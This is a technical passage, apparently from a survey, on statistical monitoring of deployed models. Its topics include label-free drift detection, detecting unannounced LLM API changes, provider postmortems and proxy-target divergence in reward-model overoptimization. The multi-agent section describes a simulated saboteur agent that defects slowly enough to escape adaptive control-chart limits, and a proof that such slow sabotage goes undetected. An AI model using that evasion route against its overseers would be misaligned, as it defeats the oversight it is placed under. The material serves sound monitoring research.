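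Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested a combination of indirect signals on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes and simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels. The signals detected every change that altered the inputs, but none that altered only the relation between inputs and fraud. No method could have detected those changes without labels, because the inputs looked the same. Such changes are likely in fraud because criminals try to make their payments look ordinary.

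### No labels

Label-free methods therefore work only under assumptions that rule out such changes. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the shares of the classes change while the items within each class look the same. For example, more patients have flu in a flu season, but flu has its usual symptoms. A change in the mix of inputs then reveals a change in the shares. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that this assumption holds in medicine, where a virus can mutate and a partly effective vaccine can alter the symptoms. Even if it holds, a change in the shares may not harm a model that separates the classes well.

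In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) try to detect harm directly. They train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. Because these predictions are usually poor, they use them only to pick out the inputs most likely to have large errors. They search labelled data from before deployment for a cutoff on predicted error that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping the share of false flags low. They then track the share of live inputs above the cutoff.

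Suppose that before deployment 20% of items have large errors. The second model correctly flags 12% of all items and falsely flags another 3%, for a total of 15%. Later the total rises to 28%. If false flags still make up at most 3% of all items, at least 25% of items must now have large errors, which is a harmful increase from 20%. For the guarantee to hold, Amoukou and colleagues have to assume that false flags make up no larger a share of all items since deployment than they did before it.

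They checked the assumption on four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed most examples of some group from the first model's training data, then gradually brought the group back, as if new customers had arrived. The second model explained less than 30% of the variation in errors. Even so, it flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors, and false flags were almost always below 25% of all flags, though they sometimes reached 40%. This is encouraging for detecting changes in who uses a model, but it is little evidence that the method would detect a change in the correct answers themselves, which would leave the second model's predictions as they were.

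Text makes the problem harder, because a stream of messages can change in countless ways and the team cannot list them in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn what to look for as it goes. Before each new item, a bettor picks a function *f* that it expects to score higher after a change. The bettor can be a classifier or a language model that proposes concepts in plain words. Its return is

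*r*ₜ = *f*(new item) − average of *f* over a calibration set

where the calibration set contains *m* items from before any change. Each new item multiplies the wealth in every open game by 1 + λ*r*ₜ, and the monitor adds up the games as in the previous section.

For example, the bettor may guess that messages now mention drug doses more often. If 10% of the calibration messages mention a dose and λ is 0.5, each new message that mentions a dose multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and any other message multiplies it by 0.95. The average factor is 1 if nothing has changed and 1.10 if the share has risen to 30%. The bettor can switch to another guess at any time, as long as it chooses *f* without looking at the calibration set.

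The calibration average is an estimate, so the ARL guarantee holds only in the limit of a large *m*. Zhou and colleagues report that 30 items were enough in practice, but so few could fail. If the true share in the example had always been 15%, a set of 30 could well contain only three such messages, and the average factor for an unchanged stream would then be 1.025. On three real streams of text and images, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, monitors that learned what to look for detected changes faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level.

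This method detects any change, harmful or not. But a bettor that works with concepts shows which concept changed, so a person can decide whether, for example, an increase in messages about drug doses matters. To tell harmful changes from harmless ones automatically, the team would have to score something tied to quality, such as a judge's verdict on each answer, and assume that the judge is right.

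*WATCH* (2025) uses weighted conformal martingales. An ordinary conformal test measures how unusual each new item is and ranks it among the earlier ones. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely, and the test accumulates evidence of change when they are not. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that it responds to any change at all. Zhou and colleagues note that weighting allows the hypothesis of "no change" to adapt. In weighted conformal methods generally, earlier items that resemble the current inputs get more weight, so a shift in the mix of inputs does not count as evidence if the weights account for it. The team has to assume that the weights are right and that the shift they account for is harmless. If the measure of unusualness uses only inputs, the test misses changes in the correct answers. A measure that compares predictions with correct answers can detect those changes, but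 it needs labels.

### CUSUM on a distance between recordings

In *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data*, Ganitidis, Athanasiou and colleagues (2024) applied label-free monitoring to a network meant to detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. They trained the network on the earlier 70% of each of two public collections of recordings, COVID-19 Sounds and COSWARA, and monitored it on the rest. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one, was low to begin with and fell from 69% to 61% on COVID-19 Sounds and from 67% to 60% on COSWARA.

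The monitor compares the recordings in each window of 7 or 10 days with the early ones. A pretrained audio network turns every recording into a list of numbers, and the monitor computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two groups:

MMD = average similarity within group *X* + average similarity within group *Y* − 2 × average similarity between them

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups is close to zero if they have the same distribution. Ganitidis and colleagues run CUSUM on the percentage change in the MMD from one window to the next. For COVID-19 Sounds, they count only the part of an increase above 20%, and they retrain the model when the running total reaches 50%.

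To link the distance to harm, they tuned these settings on labelled windows from the early period, counting a window as harmful if accuracy fell below its earlier level. This assumes the link between distance and accuracy will stay the same. For COVID-19 Sounds, the best settings detected 66% of the harmful windows and raised no false alarms, with an overall detection accuracy of 80%. These figures could come from a set of only five windows, so they are weak evidence. For COSWARA, the best settings detected 86% of the harmful windows, with a false-alarm rate of 19%. They did not set the threshold to meet a required ARL, so the false-alarm rate in long use is unknown.

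On the later COVID-19 Sounds recordings, the monitor triggered retraining five times when the network adapted without new labels, and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on infected and uninfected people) was higher after each alert. On COSWARA, the share of infected people rose from 12% in the early data to 80% in the later data, and their ages, symptoms and other conditions changed too. The weakness of the approach is that the distance responds to all these changes together. Retraining without labels gave mixed results on COSWARA, and accuracy dropped for a while after three of the four alerts. Labelling a selected set of uncertain recordings and retraining on them worked better on both collections.

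Using changes between neighbouring windows also hides slow drift, as a moving baseline does. A distance that grew by 15% per window would quadruple in ten windows without adding anything to the sum.

### When doctors act on the prediction

In medicine, a label can arrive on time and still be useless, because the model's prediction has changed the patient's outcome. TREWS, a hospital warning system, predicts which patients will develop septic shock under standard care. When it gives a warning, doctors order antibiotics sooner. If the patient then stays well, we cannot tell from the record whether the prediction was wrong or the treatment worked.

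Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, ask whether a hospital can monitor just the patients who received only standard care. Extra treatment hasn't altered these patients' outcomes, but most of them are low-risk, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 10% risk of falling ill and half have a 40% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. If nobody gets extra treatment, 25% fall ill. If doctors start giving extra treatment to 80% of the high-risk group, 500 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients remain on standard care, and 15% of them fall ill. A test on the overall illness rate among patients on standard care would signal a change even though the model is as good as before.

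One standard correction weights each untreated patient by one over the probability of going untreated. The team must know these probabilities, which shift with the doctors' trust in the model, and the correction becomes unstable when nearly all high-risk patients get treatment. Feng and colleagues avoid the weights by monitoring outcomes at each level of predicted risk. In the example, untreated patients in the two risk groups still fall ill at rates of 10% and 40%, however many patients the doctors treat.

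This works under either of two assumptions:

- **Conditional exchangeability.** Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat has nothing to do with who would have fallen ill without treatment. The team can also condition on other recorded facts that doctors use.
- **Time-constant selection bias.** Doctors may act on things that nobody recorded, but at each level of predicted risk the resulting bias stays the same over time.

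To illustrate the second, suppose that doctors notice and treat some of the sicker patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% would fall ill without treatment, but only 25% of those left untreated do. If the true risk rises to 40% and the bias stays at five points, the rate among the untreated rises to 35%. The test can still detect the change because the observed rate rises by the same ten points as the true risk, even though it is always five points too low.

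For the test itself, Feng and colleagues adapt CUSUM. In the logistic version, each untreated patient contributes a score

(*Y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × *Z*ᵢ

*Y*ᵢ is 1 if the patient fell ill and 0 otherwise, *p*ᵢ is the patient's risk as estimated from earlier patients, and *Z*ᵢ contains the variables the team conditions on, such as the model's prediction. This score is the slope of the log-likelihood in the direction of a change. It averages zero while the old relation holds, so the team does not have to specify the size of the shift. As in ordinary CUSUM, the chart statistic is the largest total over all possible start dates, but this version ignores the total's sign, so it detects both rises and falls in risk.

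A simulation updates the alarm limit as each patient arrives. It draws artificial outcomes for that patient from the estimated risks and recomputes the statistic. It then uses alpha spending again, setting the limit so that a planned share of the artificial records cross it at that point. Because the artificial records use the actual sequence of patients, a change in who goes untreated does not by itself cause false alarms. The limits also allow for error in the estimated baseline.

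In simulations with a 10% limit on false alarms, the method's false alarm rate exceeded the limit when the baseline sample was small and was close to it when the sample was large. Changes in doctors' trust mattered most when the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients. If doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, hardly any of the affected patients remained in the monitored group, and detection took much longer. Trust made little difference when the deterioration was spread evenly across low and high risks.

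Feng and colleagues also tested a violation of the second assumption by letting doctors rely more on an unrecorded factor in a way that masked the change. In the worst case, when doctors' behavior shifted at the same moment the model deteriorated, the chance of detection fell by 30%. They consider that timing unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the model deteriorated.

Retraining the model delays alarms as well. After a large shift, the median alarm came 80 patients later for a continually retrained model than for a fixed one. After a small shift, fewer than half of the runs raised an alarm, often because retraining had repaired the model first. Retraining and monitoring must use separate patients, because a model is not independent of the outcomes it was trained on.

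Finally, they replayed records of 2,434 surgical patients through a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They trained it on data from January 2018 to May 2019, started monitoring in December 2019 and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. With a 20% limit on false alarms, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020, after its statistic began to rise in May. The pandemic had changed which patients had surgery and perhaps their general health. The department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. If that change in treatment altered which patients went untreated at a given predicted risk, it broke the assumption behind the test, and the alarm may partly reflect selection.

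Monitoring raised no alarm for a version of the model that was retrained after every ten patients. But monitoring of that version began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so the result does not show that retraining would have kept the model accurate throughout. The doctors in these records had also never seen the model's predictions, so the replay could not test what happens as doctors come to trust the model more.

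No statistical adjustment can recover information about patients whom doctors always treat. Feng and colleagues point to earlier proposals to withhold the model's recommendations for a random group of patients where that is ethical. The hospital would then have outcomes that the model had not influenced.

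## Detecting unannounced changes in language-model services

Unlike a hospital that installs its own model, most users of language models don't know when the model they use changes. They send text to a provider through an API (application programming interface) and specify a model by name, but the provider can change almost everything behind that name without changing the name itself.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a language-model service can change without notice. The provider may train the model further, perhaps to block a new way around its safety rules. It may store the model's weights at lower precision to save money, or switch to a smaller model at busy times. It may also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's text. The version of Grok on the social network X ran with an altered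 system prompt in three incidents in 2025, two blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. New chips or server software can also change the model's answers unintentionally.

A user may want to know whether the model has changed at all, or whether it has become worse. Detecting a change takes much less work, because any systematic difference in the output counts and the user doesn't need correct answers to compare it with. But many changes do no harm, so detecting one is weak evidence that the model has become worse.

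### Whether the model has changed

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which give far more information than the chosen token alone. If a token's probability rises from 40% to 41%, a user who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 20,000 answers from before the change and 20,000 from after it to see a difference of two standard errors.

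One request would be enough if an unchanged model always returned the same log probabilities. It doesn't, because servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The chip that handles the request can matter too. Chauvin and colleagues therefore treat each log probability as a noisy measurement. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and repeat this several times in each of two periods. Their statistic is

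*S* = average over tokens of |mean log probability in period 1 − mean log probability in period 2|

Suppose three tokens have mean log probabilities of −1.20, −2.50 and −3.10 in the first period and −1.26, −2.44 and −3.25 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.06 and 0.15, so their mean, *S*, is 0.09. A permutation test checks whether this is larger than expected by chance. It pools the responses from both periods, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes *S* each time. The p-value is the share of these splits that give an *S* of at least 0.09.

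To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It makes 58 altered versions of a model by training it on 1 to 512 extra examples, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some of them. They applied TinyChange to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and compared their method with two others, using ten samples per prompt from each version. The AUC is the chance that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.

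| Method | Overall AUC | Smallest share of weights deleted with an AUC of at least 0.9 | Cost of one hourly sample for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Text of answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The method's overall lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap widely. Its advantages in cost and in detecting small deletions are much clearer. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one conversation, a change that no user would notice. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small add-on to the weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step.

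Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints (a model as served by one provider) every hour, for a combined 43 years of observation. A test at the 1% level would give thousands of false positives over those roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons, so they reported a change only when *S*, computed on neighbouring windows of 24 samples, was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. This rule flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

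Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two providers did not reply to questions and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The rule's false-alarm rate is unknown, because neighbouring values of *S* share most of their data and the normal curve therefore can't be used to convert 12 standard deviations into an ARL. The rule is also far less sensitive than the benchmark results suggest. An *S* of 1.0 means token probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the 37 cases probably leave out many smaller changes. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying CUSUM on the same data.

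At least one of the suspected changes looks harmless. The tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens.

### When the API returns only text

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider can also block the one-token query. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

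B3IT, the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes from a model's text output alone. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. With scores *z*ᵢ for the tokens and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At temperatures near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest score, so a small change in the scores has no visible effect unless two tokens tie for first place. Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt that produces such a tie a border input. If an update raises one of the tied scores by 0.02, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 0.01.

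Their theorem shows that, for small changes to the weights, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio goes to zero if one token is the most likely and to infinity if two or more tie for most likely, for almost every direction in which the weights might move.

To find border inputs, B3IT sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. For most of the commercial models tested, the search took fewer than 1,500 requests. B3IT then samples each border input repeatedly to record its usual mix of answers, and samples it again later to check for a change. Chauvin and colleagues report accuracy close to that of methods that use log probabilities, at a thirtieth of the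 cost of the next best text-only method. They also ran B3IT on 131 live endpoints.

Both methods test whether two periods differ, so a user who runs them every hour needs a threshold that accounts for repeated testing. Because both examine the first token of a short answer, they can miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that ends answers sooner. They work best as a cheap first check, followed by a proper test of quality when they detect a change.

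### Whether the model has become worse

*GardenBench*, the daily benchmark from the first section, tries to measure quality directly. Seven of its 11 suites use images (birds, bookshelves, a wardrobe, paint palettes, country outlines, graphs and transit maps). The other four use text (ciphers, strings hidden in long passages, logic puzzles and questions about the model itself). Cummins-Mburu and colleagues report 105 tests in one place and 102 in another, and the test counts in their list of suites add up to 107.

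The paper plots each model's daily accuracy but applies no sequential test and sets no alarm threshold, so readers have to judge by eye whether accuracy changed. It finds no consistent rise or fall in any model over the two weeks.

How small a decline such a panel can detect depends on how much its score varies between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's published accuracies on each suite imply a random spread of at most about 4 points between runs. The spread could be 2 points or less if most tests nearly always give the same result. The table shows how long the CUSUM test used earlier (*k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 standard errors) takes on average to raise an alarm, assuming that the team knows the baseline.

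| True fall | Runs to an alarm, spread of 4 points | Runs to an alarm, spread of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 38 | 10 |
| 3 points | 17 | 6 |
| 4 points | 10 | 4 |
| 8 points | 4 | 2 |

A 3-point fall could take two and a half weeks to detect in a model tested daily. Only 11 of the 16 models are tested that often, and the same fall could take four months to detect in GPT-5.5, which is tested weekly. Given a month of daily scores with a known change in the middle, a single statistical test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 4 points at the larger spread. The nineteen bookshelf and wardrobe questions hardly help, because every model already fails them most of the time and can't get much worse.

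In a trial run in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 75% on July 26, its highest result, and less the next day. OpenAI announced on July 29 that it had altered the model after release, and Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that this may explain the drop. The evidence is weak because daily scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, so the difference between two days has a standard error of 5.7 points. The score on the day after a record high will also usually be lower, even if the model hasn't changed.

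Cost is also an obstacle to testing quality this way. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day in 2025 but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The scoring rule can also make a model appear to decline. *GardenBench* requires an exact match, so a correct answer with an extra sentence counts as a failure, and Anthropic's models often added reasoning when told not to. This may be why Claude Fable 5 scored 15% on the ciphers while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 scored 73%. If an update made a model's answers wordier, its score would fall even if its ability to solve the ciphers hadn't changed. The extra text would still be a real fault for a program that reads the answers automatically.

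*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in 2023, is the best-known claim that a model had deteriorated, and it had the same problem. As Cummins-Mburu and colleagues recount, the study found that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. Critics objected that it had mistaken changes in how the model answered for lost ability. A model that gives the same answer to every yes-or-no question will score about 50% if half the numbers are prime, so a new default answer could cause a large drop by itself. Similarly, if a model starts to wrap its code in formatting marks, a grader that runs the raw text will reject code that works. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that the study compared versions that were openly different, so it is not an example of a hidden change.

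A fairer test scores format and content separately. The team can record whether the response followed the formatting instructions, then extract the answer and check whether it is correct. A fall in the format score alone suggests a change in style.

### What providers found when they investigated

Providers can miss faults for weeks even with access to their own logs and updates. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

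| Fault | Dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | From August 5, with a fix deployed on September 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 |
| A misconfiguration sometimes made unlikely tokens probable, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 to September 2 | Not given |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most probable token | From August 25 or 26, rolled back on September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Not given |

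The share of misrouted requests understates how many people the routing bug affected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server during that period. Routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. Other users saw nothing unusual, so user reports conflicted.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how the company distributed requests across its servers.

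A rough calculation shows why an average score would have missed the routing bug at first. Suppose the pass rate was 20 points lower on the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall pass rate would fall by 0.16 points. A team would have to test about 62,500 items a day to get a daily standard error that small. Even in the worst hour, the fall would be only 3.2 points. But if the team ran its usual 200 items directly on the misconfigured servers, the pass rate would be seven standard errors below normal on the first day.

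Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. By this arithmetic, those evaluations would catch a similar fault early only if the company kept a separate series for each group of servers. Its new test for unexpected characters should be more sensitive to faults of the second kind. Thai characters almost never appear in answers to English questions, so even a handful in a day's traffic is strong evidence of a fault.

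OpenAI's investigation of its coding assistant, Codex, was less conclusive. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline. The team attributed the complaints to several smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some of which came from new features.

The three Claude Code faults of March and April 2026, described in the first section, affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. Outside monitoring through the API, including *GardenBench* and both one-token methods, therefore could not have detected them. Anthropic reversed the faults on April 7, 10 and 20 but does not report what share of traffic they affected. Its internal testing was also limited, because many staff used builds of Claude Code that differed slightly from the public version. Even when engineers tested the public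 version, an unrelated change to how it displays reasoning hid the memory bug in most command-line sessions.

InfoQ (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had begun to edit straight away more often, instead of researching the problem first. A user could track this behaviour from ordinary logs without any labels, for instance by counting the files read before each edit. These counts would show a change in behaviour, but the user would still have to check whether the resulting code was worse. Anthropic's report did not verify all of her claims, though the symptoms she described closely matched the faults it identified.

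### Agents that are supposed to change

The methods described so far take an unchanged service as the normal state. But some systems are meant to change, such as groups of agents that remember what they learn and share it with one another. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts Shewhart's chart to such groups.

Monitoring a group of agents starts with asking every agent the same questions at each time step and converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between these lists measures how differently two agents answer, or how much one agent has changed over time. A statistical method then places each agent at each time on a line so that the gaps match those distances as closely as possible. A second calculation of the same kind compares the whole group at different times and reduces its state to one number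 per time step. These numbers are plotted on a control chart, whose limits come from the mean and standard deviation of a reference period. Fixed limits use an early stretch of the record as the reference period, while adaptive limits always use the most recent stretch, here 200 steps.

Helm and colleagues simulated five agents that used GPT-4o mini to answer 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed from time to time, as a share price would. Each agent started with the answers to a fifth of the questions and had to learn the rest from the other agents. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, which is chance level. Agents that kept updating did much better, but they drifted outside the fixed limits and set off repeated alarms even though they were behaving as intended. Limits that adapted to the drift raised few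 alarms.

They then made one agent sabotage the group. From step 400, it increasingly answered the others with a set phrase, up to 75% of the time. When this increase took 10 steps, the chart with adaptive limits clearly showed it. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the group and the chart mostly failed to signal the change, although the other agents' accuracy fell slowly and did not recover.

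This is the moving-baseline problem from the section on CUSUM. If the charted value rises steadily, the average of the last 200 steps lags behind it by about 100 steps' worth of drift. The drift also widens the limits, because on its own it gives those 200 values a standard deviation of about 58 steps' worth. The current value is then only about 1.7 standard deviations (100/58) from the mean. Once the drift has lasted 200 steps, the value cannot reach a limit of two or three standard deviations without added noise, however steep the drift is.

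Helm and colleagues prove that under any adaptive scheme of this kind, a saboteur that defects slowly enough can shift the group by any amount up to a certain ceiling without detection. They conjecture that every monitor will either flag legitimate learning or miss slow sabotage. That seems plausible for monitors that track only behaviour, because learning and sabotage both change the answers. Known correct answers partly solve this problem, because legitimate learning should not reduce accuracy on the 40 questions whose answers never change. A team could chart that accuracy with fixed limits and let only the behaviour chart adapt.

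The method is not yet ready for live use. The two placement steps use the whole record, so the value at step 300 depends partly on later answers, which a live monitor would not have. The agents were also simulated. To save money, Helm and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula in the repeated runs that measured how often the chart raised an alarm.

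## Building a statistic for divergence between a proxy and its target

Training is supposed to change the model, so an alarm at every change would be useless. The team wants to catch a proxy that keeps rising after the target stops rising with it. CUSUM and the betting tests take one number per checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), so the team must first decide how to combine the proxy and target scores.

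### Four candidate statistics

Write *P*ₜ and *T*ₜ for the average proxy and target scores at checkpoint *t*.

| Statistic | Calculation | Failure it catches | Healthy run it would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | *P*ₜ − *T*ₜ | The proxy rises while the target lags or falls | The target improves steadily, but more slowly than the proxy |
| Residual | *T*ₜ − (*a* + *bP*ₜ), with *a* and *b* fitted to early checkpoints | A gain on the proxy starts to bring less quality than before | The target approaches a natural ceiling |
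| Rolling correlation | Correlation of *P* and *T* over the last 20 or so checkpoints | The two scores stop moving together | Both scores level off at the end of training |
| Target slope | Slope of *T* over recent checkpoints, counted only while *P* rises | Quality gets worse | Quality dips for a while and then recovers |

Suppose that every 10 points gained on the proxy bring 8 points on the target throughout the run. The gap widens by 2 points each time, although the proxy remains a good guide. A residual with *b* = 0.8 stays near zero. The proxy and target can also use different scales, because *a* and *b* convert one to the other. However, the residual treats the early checkpoints as the standard. If the model exploited the proxy from the beginning, the fitted *b* is low and the residual stays near zero throughout.

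Rolling correlation is the least useful of the four for a series of averages. If the two scores come from different outputs, their noise is unrelated, and the correlation drops towards zero as soon as both scores level off. If they come from the same outputs, shared noise can keep the correlation high while the scores diverge. For example, if each score has a standard error of 3 points, the noise correlation is 0.8, and the proxy rises by 0.1 points per checkpoint while the target falls by 0.1, the expected correlation over 20 checkpoints drops only from 0.80 to 0.74. That drop is smaller than the correlation's sampling error of about 0.08.

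The target slope is the only one of the four that responds specifically to falling quality, but it does so slowly. With the same standard error of 3 points, a slope fitted to 20 checkpoints has a standard error of 0.12 points per checkpoint, so a target that loses 2 points over that window is hard to tell from a stable one. A window of 40 checkpoints cuts the standard error of the slope to 0.04.

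### Scoring the same outputs

The team can make the gap much less noisy by computing both scores on the same outputs. The standard error of the gap is

√(σ_P² + σ_T² − 2ρσ_Pσ_T)

where σ_P and σ_T are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With standard errors of 3 points each and a correlation of 0.8, this gives √(9 + 9 − 14.4) = 1.9 points. Two independent samples would give √18 = 4.2 points. The correlation arises because an easy prompt tends to raise both scores and a hard one to lower both, so subtracting removes much of the luck in which prompts came up.

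Without pairing, the team would need five times as many outputs for the same precision. If the gap widens by 1.9 points and stays that wide, CUSUM with the usual settings detects the change in about 10 checkpoints with paired scores and about 48 with independent ones.

The relevant ρ is the correlation across the outputs of a single checkpoint. Correlating the two series over the whole run would overstate it, because both usually rise during training. Pairing also works less well if the proxy's scores are more spread out than the target's. With a standard error of 6 points for the proxy and 3 for the target, the gap's standard error is 4.0, which is larger than the target's alone. The residual with *b* = 0.4 has a standard error of 1.8.

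### How early the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a target changes as its proxy is optimised further. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters and used its score, called the "gold" score, as the target. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of those labels to serve as proxies.

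They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to raise the proxy score. In both cases they measured how far the result had moved from the starting model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and wrote *d* for its square root. These formulas fitted the gold score:

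best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first and β how quickly the gains wear off. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the formula for best-of-*n* using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

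The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1).

In a reinforcement-learning run with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at *d* = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually grows roughly in proportion to *d*, so this example sets the two equal. They also found that, without a penalty on KL divergence, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes *d* roughly proportional to the number of steps, and the example assumes it rises by 1 every 100 steps. Scores are in standard deviations of the gold score.

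| Step | Proxy | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 3.00 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| 448 (peak) | 4.48 | 1.79 | 2.69 |
| 600 | 6.00 | 1.70 | 4.30 |
| 800 | 8.00 | 1.35 | 6.65 |

An alarm set to a gap of 0.5 would sound at about step 192, less than halfway to the peak. A team that stopped training there would miss a fifth of the available improvement. An alarm set to a fall of 0.2 from the target's best value would sound at about step 675, long after the peak. It couldn't sound much sooner, because the target stays within 0.05 of its peak from step 350 to step 550.

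The gap alarm shows that the proxy overstates the model's progress, and the decline alarm shows that further training is doing harm. A team could sensibly respond to the first by measuring the target more often, and to the second by stopping the run and going back to an earlier checkpoint. The gap doesn't change in any unusual way when the target peaks. The target stops rising when the gap widens as fast as the proxy rises, so a team with only a gap chart would have to compare those two slopes to find the peak.

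Gao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of how far the model is exploiting the proxy, but their results show that the same gap can mean different things in different runs. When they added a penalty on KL divergence, proxy scores were higher at a given distance from the starting model, but gold scores did not measurably improve. The penalised run therefore had a wider gap and equally good outputs, and a threshold set on unpenalised runs would have flagged it too early.

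The reinforcement-learning curve also appears in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's answers as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

The peak also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of human comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Beyond a divergence of about log *M*, further optimisation doesn't help. They increased *M* from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak gold score followed √log *M* closely. That 500-fold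 increase raises √log *M* by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, log *M* without the square root fitted about as well.

This lets a team roughly estimate, before a run starts, when to begin watching closely. It also implies that the peak moves when the team retrains the reward model on more data. But Aouad and colleagues tested their law by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, without training a model. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a limit of log *M* would probably be too strict for it.

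### A baseline that moves

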